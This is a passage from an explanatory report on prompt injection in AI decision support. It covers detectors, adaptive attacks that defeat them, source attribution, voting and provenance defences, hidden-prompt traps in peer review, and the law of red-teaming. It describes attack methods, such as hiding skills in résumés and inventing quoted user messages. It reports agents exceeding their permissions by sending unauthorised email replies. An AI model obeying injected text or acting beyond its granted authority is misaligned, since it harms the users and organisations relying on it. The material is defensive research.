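Attention Tracker follows which parts of the input a model attends to, and PIShield uses other internal signals. Prompt Guard caught two-thirds of the attacked résumés in the benchmark but only 5% in the hireEZ comparison, probably because the benchmark's attack was a long, explicit instruction, while most real applicants hid lists of skills.

Cutting a document into pieces and checking each one doesn't solve the problem. If a detector flags a document whenever it flags any piece, every extra piece is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest pieces, independently of one another. For a document of 30 pieces, the chance of at least one false alarm is

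$$1-0.99^{30}\approx26\%$$

Liu and colleagues found that smaller pieces led to fewer missed attacks but more false alarms, and that no piece size gave a good balance for any detector.

An attack may also succeed after being detected. The benchmark included PromptLocate, a tool that uses DataSentinel to flag a document and then tries to find and delete the injected passage. DataSentinel flagged every attacked real paper, but the attack still succeeded on 87% of them, so PromptLocate must have failed to find or delete the passage. In a separate test on papers, attacks got past PromptLocate 13% of the time when the model received only the abstract and 45% when it received the whole paper.

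These tests of defences used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and did not include PromptArmor. But the attack also works on newer models. It succeeded in 61% of cases on GPT-5.6 without a defence, averaged over the four kinds of document, compared with 8% when there was no injection.

### When half the alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose an employer receives 200,000 résumés, 1% of which contain hidden text, as in the hireEZ data. The detector catches 95% of the manipulated résumés and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

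| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 1,980 | 196,020 | 198,000 |
| Total | 3,880 | 196,120 | 200,000 |

The probability that a flagged résumé contains manipulation is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.95}{0.01\times0.95+0.99\times0.01}\approx49\%$$

Catching more of the manipulators would hardly change this. A detector that caught all 2,000 would still raise 1,980 false alarms, so only about half of its flags would be correct. Reducing its false positive rate to 0.1% would cut the false alarms to 198 and make 91% of the flags correct. The hireEZ cascade probably comes close to that rate, with an estimated 110 false alarms among about 61,300 honest résumés, or 0.18%.

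When an attack is rarer, a larger share of the detector's flags are wrong. Only about one résumé in 1,400 in the hireEZ data contained an instruction to the model. If the detector looked only for those, with the same error rates, it would find about 136 and raise about 2,000 false alarms, so 94% of its flags would be wrong.

Most published tests are too small to show whether a detector's false positive rate is low enough. Prompt Guard flagged none of the 100 honest synthetic résumés in LongPIBench. A detector with a true false positive rate of 3% could also get that result by chance, but it would wrongly flag nearly 6,000 of 198,000 honest résumés.

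### What a flag should trigger

Automatic rejection would be a poor response because, in the example above, it would turn away 1,980 honest applicants to exclude 1,900 manipulators. Many of the honest applicants would have only used a template with decorative text or a converter that left part of a watermark in the file.

Hidden text may also come from someone other than the person who submitted the file, such as a conference organiser or a colleague whose document the submitter reused. Some invisible text is useful, as when scanning software places a searchable copy of the words behind the image of a page, which it often does. A check should therefore compare the hidden words with the visible ones.

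The employer can handle most of these cases by scoring only what is visible on the page, and need not decide who is to blame. This removes the advantage of listing hidden skills without penalising an honest applicant for a stray watermark. Applying the rule to every résumé would also cover some of the manipulation that the detectors miss.

Deleting visible text because a general detector flags its wording is riskier, since this may remove a legitimate instruction that the system needs. Someone has to check whether the writer had the authority to give that instruction.

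An accusation of cheating needs stronger evidence than a flag. The hireEZ detectors show the excerpt that caused the flag, so a reviewer doesn't have to search the whole file. At two minutes each, 3,880 flags would still take about 129 hours to review. The reviewer can confirm that the text is invisible and can try to judge from its content whether it was meant to benefit the applicant, but can't see who put it there. Asking the applicant before imposing a penalty is therefore reasonable, although a denial is hard to verify.

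### Attackers who adapt to the detector

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the others target prompt injection.

In their automated attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes texts, scores how well each works and uses the best to propose better ones. For most detectors, the researchers used a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new versions and another model graded them from 1 to 10. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario and also received the detector's verdict and confidence score. The table shows the results on AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro also acting as the agent.

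| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The medians cover only scenarios where the search succeeded, and the attack figures for Protect AI exclude goals that its own deletions made impossible. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a detector. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no detector and in 49% to 81% with these four detectors. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business notes. One presented the harmful action as a step that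 company policy required, and a detector could hardly block such a text without also blocking genuine notes.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios on which both methods were tried, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Participants didn't know whether a defence was present, though they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. Keeping the detector secret evidently gave little protection against people who could keep trying.

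DataSentinel's planted test has a more specific weakness, because the detector model reads the secret key and the submitted text together. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) describes an injection that passes the test by getting the detector to return the key, but gives the main model a different task. A person can write this injection by hand, without access to either model's internals. Nasr and colleagues got past DataSentinel with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which learned from the scores of its earlier attempts. The attacker got a system meant to judge a text's sentiment to check for spam instead, by presenting sentiment as a clue to whether the text was spam.

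PromptArmor was not among the 12 defences. Shi and colleagues had tested PromptArmor themselves with adaptive attacks, which succeeded only 0.34% of the time. But the same attack texts succeeded only 37% of the time even without PromptArmor, compared with 70% for texts optimised against an undefended agent. The adaptive attacks were apparently weak, so the 0.34% figure is limited evidence that PromptArmor resists strong ones.

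Later work has taken up this kind of testing. *PISmith* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to attack seven defences, including PromptArmor, PIGuard, PromptGuard and DataSentinel. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) applies an adaptive test to its own three-layer defence for document search. The original attack planted false passages that began with a copy of the user's question, and the defence cut its success rate from 79% to 1%. When the attacker left out the copied question, the filter responsible for the whole improvement blocked none of 500 planted documents, apparently because it had recognised the copied question and not the false information after it. Success rates were then similar with and without the defence, at between 56% and 86% depending on the document collection.

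These results apply to attackers who can try repeatedly and see the result each time. A job applicant usually can't do that unless they have a copy of the same detector. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

No published test has measured how well the hireEZ detectors withstand attackers who adapt to them, and a determined applicant could probably find text that GPT-5, which makes the final judgement, would classify as accidental. Comparing the page with the extracted text is still harder to evade than checking the wording. An attacker can easily reword an instruction, but text that is in the file and not on the page creates a mismatch whatever its wording, and the attacker can remove that mismatch only by making the text visible to the recruiter.

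## Tracing which source drove a recommendation

A false claim that gets past a content detector helps an attacker only if it changes the recommendation. An organisation can test for this by removing one source, running the system again and checking whether the recommendation stays the same.

### Removing one source at a time

Suppose the office manager's assistant reads four passages about antivirus programs and recommends the program with the most points. One laboratory test gives program A 2 points, another gives it 1, and a price list gives neither program any. A planted review gives program B 4 points.

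| Passage removed | Support for A | Support for B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | B |
| Larger laboratory test | 1 | 4 | B |
| Smaller laboratory test | 2 | 4 | B |
| Price list | 3 | 4 | B |
| Planted review | 3 | 0 | A |

Only removing the review changes the recommendation, so the review was decisive.

The test fails if the attacker plants another review with the same claim. Suppose the assistant gives B 4 points whether it reads one of these reviews or both. Removing either one leaves B ahead, so the test flags neither. Removing both would expose them, but the tester doesn't know which passages to group. Among 50 passages there are 1,225 pairs to try, and about 2.1 million groups of five. The same problem can arise without an attacker. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) notes that long documents often contain the same fact in several places, so removing any one of them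 may not change the answer.

Removing honest evidence can also change the recommendation. If the fourth passage were a genuine bulletin warning that A no longer receives security updates, removing it would switch the recommendation just as removing the planted review did. A decisive source can also be wrong without any attack. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of Google's AI Overviews, which suggested putting glue in pizza sauce because the system had retrieved a joke from Reddit. A removal test identifies the passage that changed the recommendation, but someone still has to check whether it is true and whether its source had the authority to settle the question.

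### Changing a value instead

In the refund dispute, a tester could change only the figure in the buyer's evidence, from $1,074.99 to $1,061.37. If the recommended refund also changes to $1,061.37, the system took the amount from his evidence. If the refund stays at $1,074.99, the amount probably came from somewhere else.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used this method to test whether a model's answers came from the passages it cited or from its training. They replaced a value, such as a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify kept the original value. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those answers still carried a citation. A standard check, in which another model judges whether the sources support the claim, did no better than chance at finding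 these answers. A citation is therefore weak evidence of where a recommendation came from.

The replacement has to cover every copy of the original value. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the apparent share of answers from memory. The replacement also has to be plausible. Qwen2.5 7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of the records, the output of the largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, included both values and an objection to the source.

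### Attributing an output to passages

A tester could also show the model one source at a time and see which produces the suspicious recommendation. This finds planted reviews that each work alone, but misses claims that work only in combination. For example, a buyer might submit an invoice for a $175 repair and, in a separate document, a false policy that adds repair costs to refunds, when neither document alone would raise the refund.

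The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, handles both situations. Let $v(R)$ be 1 if the system gives the suspicious recommendation after reading the set of sources $R$, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ sources, the value for source $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{R\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(R\cup\{i\})-v(R)\right]$$

where $N$ is the set of all sources. This is the average change that source $i$ makes when the sources arrive in random order. If either of two planted reviews is enough, whichever arrives earlier makes the change, so each gets half the credit. If the attack needs both documents, whichever arrives later makes it, and each again gets half.

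| Attack | Score from removing one source | Score from testing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either planted source is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The attack needs both | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The exact calculation requires a run for every combination of passages, or about $10^{15}$ runs for 50 passages. Researchers therefore estimate the result from a sample of random orderings of the passages. TracLLM reduces the work by scoring groups of passages, discarding the lower-scoring half of the groups, splitting the rest and repeating until single passages remain.

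In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods on Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, they planted five false passages for each question and retrieved 50 passages. In another, they inserted a hidden instruction five times into a document of about 11,000 words. Each method had to identify the five passages most responsible for the wrong answer. The table shows the share of those passages that the researchers had planted or altered, and the time per case on a high-end graphics processor.

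| Method | False passages: correct | Seconds | Hidden instructions: correct | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage | 27% | 27 | 17% | 192 |
| Testing each passage alone | 77% | 2 | 94% | 4 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 68% | 1 | 22% | 2 |
| Shapley value, estimated | 75% | 146 | 68% | 456 |
| TracLLM | 80% | 135 | 94% | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 95% | 8 | 99% | 22 |

Removing one passage performed worst, as the antivirus example would suggest, because any of the five copies could produce the wrong answer. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) proves that an algorithm can estimate all the single-removal effects with a number of model calls that depends on the accuracy required, not on the number of sources. The test would then take less computation, but it could still miss a planted source when the remaining ones produce the same wrong answer.

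AttnTrace identifies the passages that drove an answer by using attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. When several planted passages carry the same message, they split the model's attention, so each looks less important. AttnTrace therefore repeats the measurement on random subsets of the passages, where fewer of the copies appear together. It needs access to a model's internal workings, but not necessarily those of the model that wrote the answer. In one demonstration, GPT-4o mini recommended accepting a paper that contained a hidden instruction, and AttnTrace used Llama to find the responsible passage among 18,350 words in 36 seconds.

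These accuracy figures apply only when someone already knows the output is bad. If the recommendation were honest, AttnTrace would still return the five most influential passages, and all five would be honest. It can still narrow down what a content detector has to check. On its own, DataSentinel flagged every long document in this test. When it checked only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it wrongly flagged 6% of the clean documents but missed up to 21% of the attacks, depending on their type.

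### Checking influence before an action

A system can run a removal test while it works, before it takes a consequential action such as sending a payment. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, compare the influence of each outside document with that of the user's request. For any part $X$ of the material $C$ that an agent has read, they calculate

$$\Delta_X=\log P(Y\mid C)-\log P(Y\mid C\setminus X)$$

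where $Y$ is the action the agent proposes. Suppose the probability of a payment is 0.90 with all the material, 0.80 without the user's request and 0.01 without a certain email. Using natural logarithms, the request scores about 0.12 and the email 4.5, so the email is driving the payment. CausalArmor also adjusts the scores for the length of the proposed action.

A smaller model calculates the scores in one batch to save time. If a document scores higher than the request, or within a chosen margin of it, another model removes any instructions from the document. The software also hides the agent's reasoning from after it read the document, because that reasoning may repeat the attacker's goal. Kim and colleagues report attack success rates near zero on two benchmarks, with little loss of speed or useful work.

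The comparison suits an agent whose user has said what to do better than it suits decision support, where a recommendation ought to depend on the evidence. When the system sets a refund, an honest order record could outweigh a request to "resolve this dispute" and trigger a false alarm. This might do little harm, since the cleaning step is meant to keep factual information. For the same reason, that step might also keep a false refund policy that contains no command.

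### Answering separately and voting

A system can limit the influence of any one source without having to find the planted one. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question separately from each passage or small group of passages, and software then combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore corrupt only one of the answers being combined.

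For multiple-choice questions, the software can simply count votes. Suppose the assistant reads ten sources, of which eight support program A and two support program B, and an attacker alters some of the eight.

| Sources altered | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | A |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | B |

Each altered source moves one vote from A to B, so A's lead shrinks by two. An attacker who can alter $k$ sources can't change the result if the original lead is greater than $2k$. Here the lead is six, so the result is safe against two altered sources but not three.

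Adding sources has a similar effect, because each new passage pushes the lowest-ranked one out of the top ten. Xiang and colleagues count only the honest passages certain to remain, and guarantee the result if the winner's lead among them exceeds the number of planted passages. If an attacker plants two passages, the remaining eight split 6 to 2 at worst, and the lead of four is large enough to guarantee the result. Three planted passages could leave a split of 5 to 2, where the lead is only three and a tie is possible.

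Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG can extract keywords from each answer, count each keyword once per answer, and have the model write a final answer from the common ones. It can also combine the next-token probabilities predicted separately from each passage. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much a planted passage can add.

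On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. It cut the success rates of two actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%. It could guarantee a correct answer for only 38% of the questions, because the guarantee covers every possible attack within the limit. The tests used older models, such as GPT-3.5, and focused on small numbers of planted passages, such as one in ten.

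The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker controls no more than a known number of the retrieved passages, unlike in the PoisonedRAG experiment, where nearly all were planted.
- Enough honest passages contain the answer and outnumber the planted ones.
- One passage or group is enough to answer the question. Larger groups let the model combine facts, but leave fewer votes, and a single group of ten gives no protection.

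Voting also gives every source equal authority. If a buyer submits nine documents that support a refund of $1,074.99 but the order record authorises $899.99, the recommendation should still follow the order record.

*PRA-RAG* (2026), a later defence, draws several sets of three passages from the eight retrieved and combines the model's internal representations of them. Its standard test has one planted passage among the eight. If every set is equally likely, that passage appears in 37.5% of them. With two planted passages, about 64% of the sets would contain at least one, so the method would have to work when most of its sets are contaminated.

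### Who may set this value?

The order record can outweigh nine documents if the system tracks where each value came from. Provenance tracking labels every value with its source and checks the label before the system acts on the value. In the refund dispute, the software would label $899.99 "order record" and $1,074.99 "buyer". The refund function would accept only amounts labelled "order record", so it would reject the buyer's figure however persuasive his evidence was.

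Zhang and colleagues at Amazon describe four systems that apply versions of this idea. CaMeL and FIDES track labels on values and enforce rules about them when the agent tries to act. AuthGraph works out from the user's request which sources may supply each detail of an action. ARGUS accepts support from any evidence that looks normal, so it still depends on recognising abnormal evidence.

Each field in a record needs its own label. An order record may contain an amount set by the platform and a delivery note written by the buyer. If the whole record is labelled as trusted, a false policy the buyer writes in the note will be trusted too. Text that the system writes is harder to control. A rule can require the refund amount to come from one field, but an explanation to the seller may need to draw on both parties' evidence.

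These systems block useful work when a legitimate value comes from a source that the rules don't allow. If a manager approves a higher refund by email and the rules accept only the order record, the system will reject the correct amount. Someone has to anticipate such exceptions, and each exception gives an attacker something to imitate. CaMeL's low completion rate in the Amazon benchmark shows how much useful work such restrictions can block.

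A label also cannot show that a value is true. If the platform recorded the wrong price, its label would still be correct. The applicant who claims ten years of experience instead of five would also pass the check, because he is the authorised source for that answer.

### Patterns across many cases

Some manipulation becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions. People who game a known threshold tend to stop just above it, so an employer with a threshold of 0.70 can count the scores on either side. Suppose 60 applicants score between 0.68 and 0.70, and 140 score between 0.70 and 0.72. If scores normally vary smoothly, each band should contain about 100. The standard deviation of the upper count would be

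$$\sqrt{200\times0.5\times0.5}\approx7$$

so 140 is nearly six standard deviations too high.

The most likely explanation is that about 40 applicants moved up from the lower band, but the employer can't tell which of the 140 they were. Their scores may also have risen because they took a course or because a recruiter rounded up borderline scores. An attacker who expects this check can aim for 0.80 instead. If the employer selects the top ten applicants, there is no fixed threshold to examine.

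Repeated phrasing can connect cases that look unremarkable separately. If nine apparently unconnected buyers describe the same non-existent repair policy in the same words, one person may have written all nine claims. But honest people share templates too, and an LLM can easily reword each copy. Comparing what the messages claim is therefore more useful than comparing their wording, and the marketplace can check a claim about its own policy directly. Sources can also be compared across cases. If removal tests show that one obscure web page decided 40 supplier recommendations, someone should read that page.

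An employer can also compare scores with later outcomes. Suppose 65% of people hired with scores just above the threshold used to do well in the job. If 40 of the next 140 have inflated scores and only 30% of them do well, the overall share falls to

$$\frac{100\times0.65+40\times0.30}{140}=55\%$$

A fall of that size would probably stand out from chance variation, but the employer might have to wait a year to see it. A change in the job or the labour market could cause the same fall. The employer also learns nothing about rejected applicants unless it hires a few from below the threshold for comparison.

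### Can design solve the problem?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a short proof to support their claim that agents may always fall for prompt injection. In the travel-refund example described earlier, the agent sees the same information whether the department head's approval is real or invented, so it must pay with the same probability, $p$, in both situations. It blocks a genuine refund with probability $1-p$ and pays a false one with probability $p$, so the two error rates add up to 1. A more capable model can't reduce that sum without more information.

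The proof doesn't show that every application has such a pair of situations. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on which claims the system can verify. It could check a digital signature, consult records or ask the user, though each method covers only some claims. A system with an unavoidable error rate can still be useful. If one in 100 unverifiable claims is false, an organisation might pay them all when each is for a $20 taxi fare but require a phone call before a $50,000 transfer.

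In their experiments, an email assistant without such checks, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had permission to summarise messages but not to reply. The attacker, another copy of the model, knew the assistant's standing instructions and could try up to 45 emails per scenario. It got the assistant to send a reply in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with under 1% for unrefined emails. The most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

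In a related test, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections did worse than the ordinary version, sending unauthorised replies to 88.2% of emails that falsely claimed permission, compared with 54.0%. Stating the limits of the assistant's authority helped more. When a colleague's message combined a permitted request with a forbidden one, GPT-5.4 carried out the forbidden one in 34% of scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 65%. Once the user had said that outside emails needed approval, those rates fell to zero and 12%.

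The case for security by design is that the model shouldn't make these decisions alone. Kim and colleagues say that CaMeL's separation of instructions from data offers strong conceptual guarantees. Ordinary software could defeat the invented quotation, because it has a record that the text arrived in an outside email and can check whether the user ever sent such a message. The 96.7% figure is therefore evidence against relying on the model's judgement, but little evidence about a system that enforces permissions outside the model.

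Both positions can be right about different decisions. In the refund dispute, the order record determines the amount, so a system can ensure that the buyer never sets it. Whether the item arrived damaged may depend on the buyer's word and a photograph, and no label can settle that. Decision support often exists to weigh such outside claims, so design alone can't remove the problem, but it can limit the problem to claims that nobody can check in time. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend combining a model that judges context with software that verifies claims, which is closer to the design camp than their title suggests. The remaining risk depends on how many real decisions rest on unverifiable claims, which their experiments don't measure.

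## What makes a red-team exercise authorised

An organisation can have testers attack its system to find out how many of its decisions an outsider could change. The testers may submit the same hidden list of skills as a dishonest applicant, so nobody can tell from the file alone whether it is part of a test. The test differs because someone entitled to permit it has done so. *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* (2025), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, makes the same distinction between red teams and hacking services, whose targets usually haven't consented.

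### What the permission has to cover

Permission to "test the AI" is too vague. If an employer wants to know whether manipulated résumés can reach its shortlist, for example, a usable agreement would settle six points.

| Part of the agreement | In the hiring example |
|---|---|
| An owner entitled to consent | A director signs for the employer, and the software vendor signs for its product |
| Named systems and methods | The screening software only; hidden text and false claims in résumés, but no attempts to log in to the database |
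| Dates | 2 to 13 November |
| Data rules | Invented applicants only; testers report and delete any real résumé they come across |
| A stop contact | A named person who can end the test at any hour |
| A route for reporting | Findings go to the employer and the vendor within two days |

The recruiter who uses the software every day probably can't consent to the exercise, because approving an attack isn't part of the job. The employer's security staff use the exercise's dates to decide which hidden text to treat as a real attack. The contact who can stop the exercise matters if a test résumé ends up in a live ranking, where an invented applicant in the top ten displaces a real one.

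*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar duties for outside researchers. Researchers should test only the systems in scope, avoid disrupting them and keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If the flaw exposes other people's data, they should stop, report it immediately and delete every copy.

### When the vendor's consent isn't enough

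The vendor in this example may store résumés for hundreds of employers and send them to a language model that belongs to another company. The vendor's signature covers only what it controls. Under section 17 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, access to a program or data is likewise unauthorised unless the person controls that kind of access or has consent from someone who does. Consent to test a program therefore doesn't automatically extend to all the data the program can open.

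The vendor can let testers attack its ranking software, but its contract with an employer determines whether it can let them read that employer's applicant files. The applicants also have privacy rights. Using a trial account filled with invented applicants avoids most of this problem.

The company that supplies the model may object even if the vendor and the employer both agree to the exercise. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that leading AI companies' terms prohibited many kinds of adversarial testing. They knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. If the vendor's product reaches the model through a single account, a suspension could stop the product from working for every customer.

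A test can also affect people with no contract. Someone who posts a false review on Reddit to test a shopping assistant may mislead ordinary readers. The Cornell Tech researchers avoided this by altering search results in transit to the research agents instead of posting anything.

Reporting also becomes harder when several companies are involved. If a hidden instruction gets through, the vendor may need to change how it extracts text, and the model's developer may need to change how the model treats it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report, and only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and a tester whose finding affected three companies might have to fill in three forms. The researchers built a single form that can send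 one report to several recipients. Naming the recipients in the testing agreement before the test starts can also avoid some of this work.

### "It was a test"

At least one author whose preprint contained a hidden instruction to review it favourably defended the instruction as a test of reviewers who misuse AI. The argument has some merit where a conference bans AI reviews, since the hidden text can then influence only reviewers who break the rules.

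Zhicheng Lin rejects this defence in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*. Lin argues that a genuine trap would use an instruction that doesn't help the author, such as one to review a different paper. All 18 preprints in Lin's search contained instructions to treat the paper favourably.

Those instructions would also have made poor traps, because honest reviewers write favourable reviews too. A review of the wrong paper, by contrast, is strong evidence that nobody read the right one. An author who wanted to expose a careless reviewer would also have to tell the editor about the trap. Otherwise the editor would count the inflated score, and the author would benefit from the reviewer's misconduct.

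Even a neutral trap would lack the first part of an authorised test, because reviewers answer to the conference and an author has no authority to test them. An author should take any suspicion to the editor.

Lin has become more cautious about judging the authors' motives. In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, Lin called the practice research misconduct and treated the wording as evidence of intent to manipulate. In the version published in July 2026, Lin calls it a questionable research practice and allows that some authors may have copied the text naively. Seven of the 18 preprints contained exactly the same words, which is consistent with copying. An author who copied the text may be less to blame, but still lacked permission.

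### Traps set by conference organisers

The conference organisers who hide instructions in papers come much closer to running an authorised test. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two rules for reviewers in 2026. One banned LLMs, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The ban applied only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either rule.

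The organisers then hid an instruction in every submitted PDF. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain that they drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. The hidden text told any LLM reading the file to include both phrases in its review. The number of possible pairs is

$$\frac{170{,}000\times169{,}999}{2}\approx1.4\times10^{10}$$

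so a reviewer who wrote without an LLM was very unlikely to use the right pair by accident.

The check caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers from its pool because they had used LLMs in more than half of their reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. The rejected papers' authors had nominated 398 of the 506 reviewers in exchange for having their own work reviewed.

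The 795 reviews made up about 1% of all ICML reviews, including those the ban didn't cover, so the rate among reviewers under the ban must have been higher. The check also missed some violations. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time but not always, and reviewers could remove the instruction or rewrite the model's text. Agarwal and colleagues think they may have caught only the most careless cases, in which someone uploaded the PDF and pasted the output into the form.

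False accusations were much less likely. ICML put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked each flag in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text. The penalty could still hurt innocent people, because a rejected paper may have several authors, only one of whom broke the rule, but ICML had warned that it might reject the papers of reviewers who failed in their duties.

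The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes complaints about NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, which used hidden prompts later in 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for NeurIPS, argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported overwhelming support from researchers tired of reviews pasted from AI tools. The effect on trust remains uncertain, because Shah has a stake in the method and people who complain on social media aren't a representative sample of reviewers.

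Auer found a hidden prompt in a paper, assumed that the authors had inserted it and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection only after finding another prompt in a second paper and reading about the trap on Reddit. When reviewers ask about the text, the NeurIPS organisers tell them not to penalise the paper, but a reviewer who never asks may blame the authors.

Organisers would prevent much of this confusion by announcing that they may plant such text, without revealing the wording. NeurIPS declined to discuss its prompts in detail because that would make them less effective. But ICML's method was public for almost the whole review period and still caught 506 people.

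The choice of phrases also matters. NeurIPS used some that an honest reviewer might easily write, such as "The claims of the paper", and one reviewer found the same prompt in all four of her papers. ICML's very low error estimate depends on drawing pairs of phrases at random from a long list, so it doesn't automatically apply to a design that uses common or repeated phrases.

### Testing without permission

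In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond the access granted, and violations can lead to prosecution or civil lawsuits. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues warn that AI developers could use either law against researchers, though they acknowledge that applying the CFAA to adversarial attacks on models is complicated. Someone who uploads a manipulated résumé through an employer's public form is using access the employer offered, so it isn't obvious that the access itself was unauthorised.

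In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it leaves open whether getting a weak candidate onto a shortlist exposes a "security flaw". CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, has asked the department to clarify how the policy applies to AI.

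The UK's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, and good motives are no defence. A tester who has the system owner's consent doesn't need a defence, so the lack of one mainly affects independent researchers. In December 2025 the security minister promised to create a defence for them, and in May 2026 the government announced that it would include reform of the Act in a National Security Bill.

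The plans were narrow, according to people briefed on them who spoke to the news site Recorded Future News for The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. The defence would:

- cover only the scanning of systems connected to the internet
- require researchers to stop as soon as they identified a weakness
- apply only to British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people hold, or 0.4% of the country's cybersecurity workforce
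- require those people to carry out the tests themselves.

Such a defence would hardly help anyone testing AI decision support. An injection may work in one run and fail in the next, so a researcher who has to stop after the first success can't measure the attack success rate. The plans also didn't address whether a test carried out by an AI agent counts as one carried out by a person. The government said it was still refining the plans.

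Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK '26* (2026) reports that a Portuguese law from 2025 protects good-faith researchers even in some cases where they lack explicit permission. They must act only to find weaknesses, report them immediately and avoid harmful methods. Within 10 days of the problem being resolved, they must also delete any data they obtained.

### Safe harbours for AI research

A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who follow stated rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers offer two kinds. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. Under a technical one, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would offer an appeal if it did. Universities or other independent bodies could decide who gets access, so that a company couldn't favour researchers it liked.

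The proposal covered any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, because existing safe harbours mostly protected traditional security research. It also objected to companies deciding alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that right at the time.

Attackers might claim to be researchers to gain protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people did, and that anyone who broke the rules would lose it. That works better for the legal promise than the technical one, since a company may have to decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user intends.

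Companies have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft. In March 2026 it also launched a reward programme for safety and abuse problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that organisations using its platform can choose to adopt. Under HackerOne's terms, an organisation shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith and can't withdraw protection retroactively.

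HackerOne's version of this promise binds only the organisation that adopts it and doesn't add systems to the scope of permitted tests. A model developer's promise therefore doesn't authorise an attack on an employer that uses the model. A company also can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide safe harbours as well.

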